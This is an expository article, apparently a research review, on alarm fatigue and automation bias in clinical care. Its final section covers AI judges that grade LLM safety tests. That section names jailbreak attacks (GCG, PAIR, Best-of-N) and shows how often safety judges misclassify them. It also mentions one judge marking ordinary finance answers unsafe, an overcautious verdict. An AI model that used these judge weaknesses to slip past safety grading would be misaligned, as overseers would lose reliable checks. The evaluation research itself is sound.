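False alarms should mainly reduce compliance, because a nurse who answers an alarm and finds the patient fine has less reason to hurry next time. Misses should mainly reduce reliance, since she has reason to check on her other patients more often after one deteriorates without an alarm. But she notices every false alarm she answers, while she learns of a miss only if someone later discovers that the patient was ill. She may therefore stop trusting the alarms long before she stops assuming that a patient is fine when the monitor is silent.

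Laboratory experiments support the effect on compliance. *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (Bonafide, Lin and colleagues, 2015) cites experiments, including one by Getty and colleagues, in which people exposed to many false alarms quickly learned to ignore alarms or respond more slowly. Reliance can also be strong. In a study by Lyell and colleagues, medical students did worse with a silent system than with no system.

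The two effects are probably not independent, though. Ancker and colleagues cite work by Dixon, Wickens and McCarley on compliance and reliance as evidence that frequent false alarms can worsen people's performance on the whole task by dividing their attention. A nurse who keeps answering false alarms has less time for patients whose monitors are silent.

False alarms can also cause misses when staff ignore alarms or change their settings. At a children's unit in Malawi, nurses ignored the monitors because they struggled to tell real alarms from false ones, according to *Implementing the IMPALA continuous monitoring system for paediatric critical care in Malawi*. Observers also saw nurses move the alarm thresholds to very high or low values, or switch the alarms off. After such changes, staff can infer much less about a patient's condition from a silent monitor, but a colleague who doesn't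 know about the change may still find the silence reassuring.

### What happens at the bedside

In 2010, newspapers reported the death of a patient at a prestigious US medical centre whose monitor had given several low heart rate alarms before a cardiac arrest. Nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing the alarms, and federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

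The number of alarms makes the case less surprising. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded every monitor alarm for 461 adults in intensive care at the University of California, San Francisco, over 31 days. The monitors produced more than 2.5 million alarms. Most were silent on-screen messages, but 381,560 made a sound. That is 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

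Trained nurses checked 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms and judged 88.8% of them false. That percentage applies only to the six types of rhythm alarm they checked, not to all 2.5 million alarms. Even among the 168 alarms that correctly identified ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous fast rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to need treatment.

Bonafide and colleagues classify alarms by whether they are valid and actionable, rather than as true or false. An alarm is valid if it correctly identifies the patient's state, and actionable if it is valid and also leads, or should have led, to treatment or a consultation. They filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours. In intensive care, 76% of alarms about a patient's condition were valid but only 13% were actionable. On the general ward, 39% were valid and 1% were actionable. More accurate sensors would reduce unnecessary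 alarms on the ward, but in intensive care most unnecessary alarms came from correct measurements.

The researchers then measured how long nurses took to check on a patient after a potentially critical alarm when no clinician was in the room. They grouped the alarms by how many non-actionable alarms the same patient had set off in the previous two hours.

| Non-actionable alarms in previous two hours | Intensive care: median response | Intensive care: 90% answered within | Ward: median response | Ward: 90% answered within |
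|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 min | 18.6 min | 9.8 min | 25.0 min |
| 30–79 | 6.3 min | 22.5 min | 11.6 min | 44.6 min |
| 80 or more | 16.0 min | 32.0 min | 8.3 min | 63.8 min |

In intensive care, the median response time was ten times as long after 80 or more non-actionable alarms as after fewer than 30. On the ward, the median hardly changed, but the slowest responses became much slower. Few of the alarms studied came after that many non-actionable ones, only 27 in intensive care and 58 on the ward.

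Alert fatigue would produce this pattern, but the study could not adjust for workload or for how ill the patients were. A nurse may also have good reason to wait. If she has just seen a restless baby repeatedly dislodge a sensor, she can reasonably guess why the alarm has sounded again. Most alarms also sent a text to the nurse's phone, but it gave only the room number and the word "monitor", so she could not use it to decide which alarm was urgent.

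*Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (Bonafide, Localio and Holmes, 2017), a larger study by the same group, tested more of these factors with 38 nurses and 100 children on a medical unit. Only 50 of 11,745 alarms were actionable, and the adjusted median response time was 10.4 minutes, according to *Study: These factors impact nurse response time to bedside monitor alarms* (Becker's Hospital Review).

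Fierce Healthcare's *Alarm fatigue* reports that nurses responded faster early in a shift, when they had less than a year's experience, and when they had only one patient. They were also faster if they had already responded to an alarm that needed intervention, or if the alarm was for a lethal heart rhythm. The effects of experience and of an earlier real emergency suggest that nurses learn how far to trust alarms, and the effect of having one patient suggests that workload matters too. Because nurses answered alarms for lethal rhythms faster, they can't have been ignoring all alarms equally.

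*Nurse Responses to Physiologic Monitor Alarms on a General Pediatric Unit* (2019) reports that nurses observed at work did not respond to 67% of alarms. Healio's *Nurse response rate to monitor alarms low in hospital pediatric units* (2019) adds that the nurses frequently found no need for further assessment or treatment. A low response rate can therefore reflect good judgement as well as neglect.

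### Why an override rate is hard to interpret

The same problem affects software alerts. A review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts, including interaction alerts. Ancker and colleagues, who cite this range, found that clinicians in their own study accepted fewer than 1% of interaction and allergy alerts.

*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) reports a similarly high override rate at a large Alabama hospital, where prescribers overrode 98.9% of 101,492 allergy alerts in 2023. Many of these overrides were probably correct. Only 9.7% of the alerts were for the exact drug on the patient's allergy list, and the rest were for related drugs. In 70% of cases, the patient had already received the drug that triggered the alert.

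Yet prescribers also overrode 98.8% of alerts for patients with no record of having received the drug, and 98.5% of alerts where the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening. If they had been weighing each alert, these rates would probably differ more. Physicians at the hospital told the researchers informally that they often expect these alerts and pick a meaningless reason to get past them. The recorded reasons are therefore weak evidence of what a prescriber thought.

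Suppose two hospitals each produce 1,000 alerts, of which 100 are correct. Doctors at the first hospital read every alert, accept the 100 correct ones and override the other 900. Doctors at the second click past nine in ten without reading them and accept the rest, so they override 810 of the wrong alerts and 90 of the correct ones. Both hospitals have a 90% override rate, but only the second has a safety problem.

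To tell justified overrides from unjustified ones, a study has to record whether each alert was appropriate for that patient. Independent reviewers should judge this for both accepted and overridden alerts, using only the information available at the time and without knowing what the clinician did. The study should also record what else the clinician did, such as lowering a dose or ordering a test, and whether the patient suffered harm that following the alert would have prevented. To show that fatigue caused the unjustified overrides, it also has to compare responses to similar alerts when clinicians see few alerts and when they see many.

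Ancker and colleagues describe a chart review in which experts identified inappropriate overrides of drug interaction alerts. The only factor associated with these overrides was the number of noncritical alerts that appeared at the same time. The study was small, but it is better evidence of harmful overload than a high override rate, because the experts separated inappropriate overrides from appropriate ones. Masud and colleagues cite research linking inappropriate overrides to a sixfold increase in the risk of harm from drugs.

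An alert can also change care even when doctors override it most of the time. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (Samal, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analyzed a randomized trial of an alert for patients with chronic kidney disease and high blood pressure. Doctors overrode 59.6% of the 1,243 alerts and postponed another 14.6%. Their most common reasons were that they would repeat the blood pressure measurement, review the chart or discuss the drug with the patient.

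Doctors who saw the alerts placed the recommended orders for 49.9% of patients, compared with 34.6% in the group whose alerts stayed hidden, and blood pressure differed significantly between the groups. Many doctors apparently followed the advice later, outside the alert, so counting only clicks would have classified those alerts as failures.

Doctors can also be wrong to accept an alert. The researchers found four cases in which a doctor seemed to have ordered a drug through the alert by mistake. One patient noticed a blood pressure drug on a visit summary and wrote that they had never taken it.

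### Retiring and redesigning alerts

Hospitals have tried to reduce alert fatigue by removing useless alerts. In one study that Ancker and colleagues cite, a children's hospital retired irrelevant drug interaction alerts, and pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86%. The rate could have fallen this much even if the pharmacists paid no more attention to alerts than before. Suppose they override 93 of 100 alerts, and the hospital removes 50 of those 93. They then override 43 of the remaining 50, or 86%, and accept the same seven as before.

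Removing 50 useless interruptions is worthwhile because it saves time. But to show that attention also improved, the hospital would need to find that pharmacists accepted more of the remaining appropriate alerts. It would also need to check that none of the retired alerts would have prevented harm.

Masud and colleagues suggest that their hospital could safely suppress 52% to 70% of its allergy alerts, but they did not test this. The 70% includes all alerts for patients who had received the drug before. For some of these patients, the only recorded doses came before the allergy entry, so one of those doses may have caused the reaction. The 52% includes only alerts for patients who had received the drug after the allergy was recorded, which is better evidence that they tolerate it. Even so, a record of a dose doesn't show what happened afterwards.

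Other hospitals keep the alerts but change how they appear. Tiering interrupts clinicians only for the most serious warnings and shows the rest less prominently. Some systems require clinicians to give a reason for every override, and others use machine learning to suppress alerts that clinicians are likely to reject. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026), a review by Alruwaili, Paul-Chima and Nneoma, treats such methods as promising. But it notes that the research on AI decision support consists mainly of single-site studies, and it calls for multi-site trials with harm from drugs as the main outcome.

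Requiring a reason also has drawbacks. In the kidney disease trial, doctors had to accept the alert, postpone it or explain why they had overridden it before they could close it. Some gave useful explanations, such as a previous dangerous reaction to the recommended drug. One typed only "x", and another asked in capital letters for the removal of an alert that stopped them from starting a visit. Postponing required no explanation, so some doctors may have postponed the alert to avoid giving one.

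Training can help a little even if the number of alarms stays the same. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* reports that intensive care nurses handled 46.9% of alarms effectively after receiving a manual on managing them, up from 38.9%. They still silenced, delayed or ignored more than half. The study only compared results before and after the nurses received the manual, so other changes on the units may have contributed.

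These figures all leave out the real problems that staff or software missed after the change. An alert programme could therefore show fewer interruptions and a better override rate even though patients were less safe. One precaution is to keep a retired rule running with its alerts hidden and review the patients it would have flagged.

The number of alarms may also grow as hospitals monitor more patients continuously. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (Shaw, Shaw and Janes, 2026) reviews 67 studies of wearable sensors. The devices consistently helped staff recognise deterioration earlier, but the review lists alarm overload among the challenges for nurses. It did not assess the quality of the studies, so it can't show whether the earlier warnings are worth the extra alarms.

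### Finding alerts that malfunction

Sometimes clinicians override an alert because it no longer works as its designers intended. In *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases at the Mayo Clinic. They examined about 1,500 different interruptive alerts from the first half of 2023, excluding drug interaction and allergy warnings. Eleven of these alerts accounted for nearly half of all overrides.

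The team ranked alerts by how often staff overrode them, plotted the trends, and asked a panel of more than 30 clinicians and technical staff to explain them. The biggest source of overrides was a reminder that nobody had verified a patient's home medications. It appeared about 303,000 times in six months, and staff took no action 99% of the time. The panel found that it interrupted physicians who opened the medication list before the pharmacist had finished with it. Another alert, meant to identify patients at risk of suicide, responded to old diagnoses on the patient's problem list, such as depression, instead of the reason for admission. Several others existed to meet regulatory requirements, so the hospital could not simply remove them.

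Three of the 11 alerts had increased sharply during the period. One, which warned that a patient was not under the right isolation precautions for an infection, surged in April 2023. Technical staff found no logical errors in the alert or recent changes to it. Interviews with clinical staff suggested that a policy change was the cause, because the Mayo Clinic had stopped requiring everyone to wear masks around that time. An alert can become a nuisance when hospital practice changes, even if its code stays the same.

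Override rates are more useful for this kind of search than for measuring fatigue. A hospital can investigate alerts with very high or rising rates, and people who know the work can then find out why they are being overridden. But an alert that malfunctions and stops appearing produces no overrides. Al Wahsh and colleagues also looked for sudden increases or decreases in how often an alert appeared, and a sudden decrease could reveal such a failure. Ward staff might not notice it, especially if they have come to treat the absence of an alert as a sign that the patient is safe.

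## Why clinicians follow wrong automated advice

A wrong alert can mislead even clinicians who override most alerts. In Lyell and colleagues' experiment, false alerts often led medical students to withhold safe drugs. Newer systems also suggest a category for a mammogram or write out a diagnosis with reasons. The usual safeguard is a clinician who reviews the output, but the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) cautions that people do not always review AI output effectively or consistently.

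### How deference arises

Clinicians may defer to a system because it has been right so far. A radiologist who has seen it get ten mammograms right has some reason to trust it on the eleventh, but ten cases are weak evidence. A system that is wrong one time in ten will get its first ten cases right about 35% of the time, and one that is wrong one time in five will do so about 11% of the time. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues made the system's first ten suggestions correct to give it credibility. No group saw early mistakes, so the experiment can't show how much the good start mattered.

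Checking also takes effort. A radiologist can check a mark on a mammogram by looking at that area, but a physician checking a written diagnosis has to work through much of the case again. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) suggests that this may be why AI has improved detection in trials of mammography and colonoscopy but did not improve open-ended diagnosis in the one trial he found. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which users deferred more when the advice was harder to verify.

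A suggestion that appears early can anchor a clinician's judgement, so that later thinking stays close to it. A physician who sees "pulmonary embolism" on the screen before examining the patient may ask mainly about chest pain and breathlessness. Researchers could measure anchoring by randomly assigning some physicians to see the advice at the start and others to see it only after writing down their own diagnosis. In a study of 70 clinicians, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested a system in which the clinician and the AI assess the case independently before the software writes a synthesis.

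Language models may add to the problem because they write in the same confident style whether they are right or wrong. NEJM Clinician calls this a "fluency trap". This explanation is plausible, but Sánchez found no study that tested it directly. A test would have to present the same wrong diagnosis to some physicians in confident wording and to others in hesitant wording.

Of these explanations, reduced checking has the most direct evidence, because researchers have tracked where radiologists look.

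### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images, which helps determine what happens to the patient next. For each mammogram, the radiologists saw a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
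|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists did almost equally well when the suggestions were correct. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but still gave the wrong category in more than half of cases. Inexperienced radiologists were significantly more likely than the others to follow a suggestion that was too high, which could lead to unnecessary further tests.

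The drop from 80% to 20% includes any benefit from correct suggestions as well as the harm from wrong ones. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the study did not measure how well the radiologists would have done unaided. If the inexperienced group would have rated 60% correctly on their own, for example, correct suggestions raised their accuracy by 20 points and wrong ones lowered it by 40.

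The setting was also artificial. The researchers made up the suggestions, and the ratings didn't affect any patients. Sánchez points out that 12 errors in 40 cases is far above the error rate of systems in clinical use. The figures for very experienced radiologists come from only five people. The study is good evidence that radiologists at all levels of experience are susceptible to wrong advice, but it doesn't show how often they follow it in routine screening.

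According to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), the radiologists also read faster as the session went on. They may have been checking less, or getting used to the software.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compares readings with and without AI marks, which the mammography experiment did not do. Nine readers assessed 20 brain scans both ways. When the AI had wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated only 23.3% of scans as unremarkable, compared with 63.3% when they read the scans unaided. That share fell less among moderately experienced readers, from 60% to 46.7%, and did not change among very experienced readers. Experience seems to have protected readers better here than in the mammography study, but each percentage is based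 on only 30 readings.

A team led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham used eye tracking to test whether readers check mammograms less when they use AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes how ten readers assessed 60 mammograms unaided and again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. The AI had missed 14 cancers in the set. The readers' median sensitivity for these cancers fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI. When the AI didn't mark a cancer, many readers apparently mistook it for normal tissue.

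The readers looked a little less at these cases, fixating 0.44 times per second instead of 0.47, with each fixation lasting 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. These small differences probably can't explain the whole loss of 32 percentage points. Some readers may have looked at the tumour and dismissed it because the software had not marked it.

The readers did not follow every mark, though. Among normal mammograms that the AI wrongly marked, specificity rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it. In one published example, the AI put three marks on a normal mammogram with suspicion scores between 10% and 35%, and the number of readers who wanted to recall the woman fell from six to two. The low scores may have reassured them. But everyone read without AI first, so readers may also have become more reluctant to recall anyone by the second round. That would raise specificity and lower sensitivity even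 if the AI had no effect.

### Wrong diagnoses from ChatGPT

Physicians who know about AI errors could be better at catching them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial that Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult diagnostic recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional resources.

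Half of the physicians received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in three of the six. Three physicians who did not know which group each answer came from then scored it on the possible diagnoses it listed, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% in the group with unaltered recommendations and 73.3% in the group with planted errors, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. The first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second, an adjusted difference of about 18 points.

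These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the planted errors lowered scores on the affected cases by about 28 points. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of the physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice may have been larger. But a physician who spotted an error in one case might have rejected good advice in the next, so some of the loss may have come from the unaltered cases.

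Even after the training, the physicians were clearly still influenced by wrong advice. But the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped. It also had no group without ChatGPT. It compared physicians who received mostly error-free help with physicians whose help was wrong half the time, and physicians working alone might have scored anywhere between the two groups or outside them. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) has since tested a different remedy.

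### Automation bias or wrong information

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, who study diagnostic reasoning, object that the trial shows the effect of wrong information in general. Physicians would probably also do worse after reading a wrong answer in a textbook or hearing one from a senior colleague. To call the result automation bias, researchers would need to show that getting the advice from a machine made a difference.

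A further control group could separate the two readings. Its members would see the same wrong recommendations, but labeled as coming from a human specialist. Another group would receive no advice, as a baseline. Suppose physicians score 75% without advice and 60% with wrong advice from an AI. If those who think the advice came from a specialist also score 60%, the 15-point drop comes from the wrong information. If they score 70%, the wrong information accounts for only five of those points, and the other ten are specific to automation.

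Sánchez describes a similar experiment, in which physicians received the same incorrect advice labeled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. The advice lowered their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. This supports the objection and suggests that the 14-point difference in Pakistan is mostly the ordinary effect of bad advice.

The objection has limits, though, because a label captures only part of the difference between software and a colleague. Software responds within seconds, is available for every patient and may have been right for months. All of this could lead physicians to check its advice less, and a short experiment would not detect that effect. Physicians could also read and evaluate the labelled advice, so the experiment doesn't cover cases in which the software misses a problem and shows nothing.

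The right remedy depends on why physicians follow wrong advice. If they give too much weight to any confident advice, a course about language models addresses only one source of it. Software errors can also spread further than a colleague's, because the same faulty software can give the same wrong answer to every physician in a hospital who sees a similar patient.

### Errors that physicians copy and errors they share

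A physician who makes the same mistake as an AI system may not have copied it, because some cases mislead both. A study can account for this by recording what the AI would have suggested to physicians who could not see its advice.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) describes an experiment with 13 family physicians in Madrid. Each held 20 voice consultations with simulated patients based on deliberately difficult cases. In 140 of the 260 consultations, chosen at random, an AI assistant listened to the conversation and displayed possible diagnoses and questions to ask. In the other 120, it also produced suggestions, but the physician did not see them. The researchers planted no errors, but the assistant's main suggestion was still wrong in 98 consultations.

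The physicians' first diagnosis matched the wrong suggestion in 56.9% of consultations when they could see it and in 40.4% when they could not. Most of the matches would therefore probably have happened anyway, and only the difference of about 17 percentage points can be an effect of showing the suggestion. Even that effect is uncertain, because the difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.09) and the confidence interval ran from a small reduction in matches to an increase of 37 percentage points.

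Studies that never hide the AI's suggestion can't make this correction. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation with residents who assessed breast images, classified any answer that matched the AI's wrong suggestion as automation bias. By that method, the Madrid result would be 57% instead of 17 percentage points. Dratsch and colleagues' figures may also overstate automation bias, because some radiologists might have chosen the wrong category without a suggestion.

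*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined whether specialists copied from a chatbot's reports in real consultations. The trial included 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. Two-thirds of the patients first described their problem to the chatbot, which wrote a report with a medical history, preliminary diagnoses and suggested tests. Specialists read the report for an average of 15 seconds before seeing the patient. Consultations took 3.1 minutes when patients had used the chatbot on their own and 4.4 minutes when they had not used it.

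Tao and colleagues tested whether specialists had adopted the chatbot's assessments by training a classifier to distinguish the notes of patients with chatbot reports from those of patients without them. They used 876 notes, a third of them for testing. The classifier did no better than chance, with an F1 score (a combination of precision and sensitivity) of 0.57. Separate comparisons of the history, examination, diagnoses, tests and treatments also found no significant differences. The researchers call this compelling evidence that physicians did not directly adopt the chatbot's content.

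That conclusion is too strong. The researchers put the report on the patient's phone so that specialists could not paste it into their notes, which partly explains the absence of copied text. A specialist could still have changed a diagnosis because of the report, and a classifier would be unlikely to detect this, since a note that says "gastritis" instead of "gallstones" looks like any other note. Among the specialists who found the chatbot useful, 87.5% named its preliminary diagnoses as one of its most valuable features, which suggests that they took those diagnoses into account.

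The specialists' recorded diagnoses agreed with the chatbot's in 66.7% of cases. Most of the remaining notes contained no diagnosis, and outright disagreement was rare. We would expect high agreement if the chatbot was usually right, but also if specialists usually deferred to it. The researchers could have separated these explanations by letting the control patients use the chatbot too and hiding the reports from their doctors, as in Madrid. The trial also had no planted errors, so it provides little evidence of what specialists do when the report is wrong.

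### Weighing right advice against wrong advice

Automated advice can be worth having even if clinicians follow some of its errors. Its overall effect on accuracy depends on how much clinicians gain when it is right, how much they lose when it is wrong, and how often it is wrong:

change in accuracy = (1 − error rate) × gain from right advice − error rate × loss from wrong advice

Measuring how much correct advice helps and incorrect advice harms requires a baseline of accuracy without advice. A simulated study in which 223 healthcare professionals assessed wounds included one. Liu and colleagues summarise it as showing that correct AI support raised the probability of an accurate decision by a factor of ten, while incorrect support pushed accuracy significantly below the baseline. The factor of ten probably refers to odds, because a probability can only rise tenfold if it starts at 10% or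 less, which would mean that the professionals were wrong at least 90% of the time without help. Multiplying the odds by ten would raise accuracy from 50% to 91%, for example.

The Madrid study's published counts allow a rough estimate of both effects for the physician's first diagnosis.

| Physician's first diagnosis correct | Suggestion hidden | Suggestion shown |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant was right | 47 of 73 (64%) | 73 of 89 (82%) |
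| Assistant was wrong | 14 of 47 (30%) | 6 of 51 (12%) |

The bottom row is an inference that assumes every correct first diagnosis that did not match a correct suggestion came from a consultation in which the assistant was wrong. The numbers are small and are not adjusted for differences between physicians or cases. Still, seeing the suggestion appears to have raised diagnostic accuracy by about 18 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by about the same amount when it was wrong. The physicians seem to have moved towards the suggestion whether or not it was right.

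When correct advice helps as much as wrong advice hurts, the assistant helps overall if it is right more than half the time. It was wrong in 38% of these difficult cases, which gives a net gain of about 4 points in first diagnoses. Cusacovich and colleagues found a larger benefit on their main measure, which counted a consultation as a success if any of up to three diagnoses was correct. Adjusted accuracy on that measure rose from 62.3% to 74.6%. A physician who can list three diagnoses can add the assistant's suggestion without giving up her own, so wrong advice does less damage.

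This benefit may not carry over to ordinary practice. The physicians without the assistant could not use any other diagnostic aid, and the company that makes the assistant is one of the study's listed affiliations. In the study, the assistant raised accuracy by 44 points in the hardest quarter of cases and lowered it by 8 points in the easiest quarter. Chance alone would produce some of this pattern, because the study defined difficulty by how well the unaided physicians had done, with only about three unaided consultations per case. A case that three physicians happened to get right would count as easy, and the assisted group could then only match that result or do worse. It would also make sense for advice to help least where physicians need it least.

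### How the planted error rate drives the result

Researchers who plant errors choose the error rate, which can determine whether the advice seems helpful or harmful. Suppose again that Dratsch and colleagues' inexperienced radiologists would have rated 60% of mammograms correctly without advice, and that they always responded to right and wrong suggestions as they did in the experiment.

| Share of suggestions that are wrong | Overall accuracy with suggestions | Change from 60% unaided |
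|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | +17 points |
| 30%, as in the experiment | 62% | +2 points |
| 50% | 50% | −10 points |

The radiologists are equally susceptible to wrong advice in each row, yet the result changes from a large benefit to a serious harm. The same applies to the trial in Pakistan, where half of the altered group's recommendations were wrong. If errors lowered physicians' scores by 28 points on each affected case, the average score would fall by 14 points with errors in half of cases, but by only 1.4 points with errors in one case in 20. A planted-error study can show that people follow wrong advice, but readers should not treat its average score as the expected effect of a real system.

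A high error rate may also make people more careful. Radiologists have good reason to check a suggestion after noticing several bad ones in one sitting, but if only one case in 200 contains an error, they may have stopped checking by the time it appears. Experiments with many errors could therefore exaggerate the total harm while underestimating how likely clinicians are to follow any single error. Researchers could test this by giving groups different error rates and comparing how often they follow the same wrong suggestion.

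Average accuracy also weights all mistakes equally. A missed cancer usually does more harm than an unnecessary recall, so a system could raise accuracy and still leave patients worse off if its errors were mainly misses.

The best evidence on whether automated advice does more good than harm comes from trials of real systems with their natural error rates. In a Swedish trial of almost 106,000 women that Sánchez reviews, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading by two radiologists, and the screen-reading workload fell by 44%. If radiologists had often overlooked cancers that the AI had missed, more cancers should have appeared between screening rounds. The rate of these cancers was slightly lower with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76, although the difference was not statistically significant. Some women may still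 have been harmed because a radiologist trusted the AI, but in this programme the benefits seem to have outweighed such harms.

Regular use of AI may gradually weaken doctors' own skills, an effect that a comparison of assisted and unassisted readings can miss. At four Polish endoscopy centres, 19 experienced doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies done without AI before the centres introduced detection software, and in 22.4% of those done without it afterwards. Sánchez treats this as an early signal, because the study compared two three-month periods and other things may have changed between them. If regular use does weaken doctors' skills, they will also become less able to recognise the AI's mistakes.

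Hospitals can't avoid the problem by giving AI only to experienced staff, because they would lose much of the benefit. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, a study on collapsed lungs, notes that junior doctors tend to gain the most from correct alerts and can lose the most from incorrect ones. But emergency medicine specialists in the study also improved, by 42.6 percentage points on subtle cases, so experienced doctors may need the help too.

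Clinicians can also make errors by deferring too little. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez also reviews, 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, those without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians with access may have written poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression; the trial did not measure which. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, calls the rejection of useful automated advice algorithmic aversion and lists it alongside automation bias. Physicians taught only to be more sceptical of AI might follow fewer of its errors but also reject more of its correct answers.

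## How AI judges grade safety tests, and how often they are wrong

Safety tests of language models can produce thousands of answers, too many for people to read, so an AI judge usually grades them. Several teams have compared such judges with human labels and found error rates from 10% to about 50%. The rates vary partly because the judges differ and partly because the teams chose different kinds of answers to label.

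### How a judge reaches a verdict

The simplest judges search for phrases. In *SARSteer*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a way to make models that take spoken questions refuse harmful ones. They measured refusals by checking each answer against a list of phrases that includes "I'm sorry", "I cannot" and "avoid". This takes little computation, but an answer that explained how to build a weapon and advised the reader to avoid sparks would count as a refusal. To measure the attack success rate, they used a small language model that other researchers had trained on human verdicts.

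Other judges are general-purpose models that follow written instructions. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Sonnet 3.5 to grade emails drafted by an AI office assistant. The prompt lists five kinds of violation, such as leaking private data or making a commitment without authority, and instructs the judge to ignore typos and gaps in knowledge. The judge writes two to five sentences of reasoning and then the word "safe" or "unsafe". It gives no numerical score, so the cutoff between safe and unsafe depends on the wording of the prompt. Adding a sixth kind of violation would probably increase the number of emails graded unsafe.

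AI judges don't fully follow their instructions. Reynolds (2026), in *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*, cites an experiment by Alloula and colleagues that gave judges modified definitions of safety. If the judges had applied the new definitions faithfully, more than 15% of their verdicts would have changed, but only 5% did on average. Judges seem to rely partly on ideas of safety from their own training, and these ideas differ between judges. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, asked six models whether answers to questions about matters such as personal finance were safe. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of the answers unsafe, on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice.

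Judges that produce a number need an explicit threshold. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) combined three trained classifiers, one of which gives a separate probability for each of four kinds of harm. That classifier flagged an answer if any of the four probabilities exceeded 0.5, and the answer counted as unsafe if at least two of the three classifiers flagged it.

Both rules affect the error rate. If each of the four probabilities wrongly exceeded 0.5 for 5% of safe answers, and these errors were independent, the classifier would flag about 19% of safe answers. The majority vote can reduce errors. If three classifiers each wrongly flagged 10% of safe answers, and their errors were independent, the majority would wrongly flag only 2.8%. If they all made the same mistakes, the majority would still wrongly flag 10%.

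### The "Coin Flip" audit

The largest comparison of AI judges with human labels is *A Coin Flip for Safety*, a March 2026 audit of 6,642 answers. The researchers gave four open models of different sizes 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, both directly and using four attacks (GCG, GCG-REINFORCE, Best-of-N and PAIR). People scored the answers from 1, a clear refusal, to 5, full compliance. Answers that scored 3 or more counted as harmful, including partial answers with heavy caveats.

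The audit compared these labels with the verdicts of four widely used judges. For the main test, the researchers selected 2,746 answers, half harmful and half harmless in every combination of model and attack, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The HarmBench judge was right for 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to direct requests and 58% of Gemma-27-B's. The audit gives the judges' average accuracy as 57% in one place and 53% in another.

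If a badly chosen threshold were the only cause of these results, the judge would still rank the answers well and its AUROC would be high. For a judge called JailJudge, the AUROC on answers from Llama-3.1-8B ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack, which is too low for any threshold to produce accurate verdicts.

Using more judges didn't solve the problem either. Their average scores showed no clear correlation with the human ratings, and for several of the 100 requests the judges were almost unanimous and consistently wrong. On answers that all the other judges had got wrong, the remaining judge's accuracy fell as low as 17%. The judges evidently share many of their mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that a verdict is correct.

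### Which answers the audit left out

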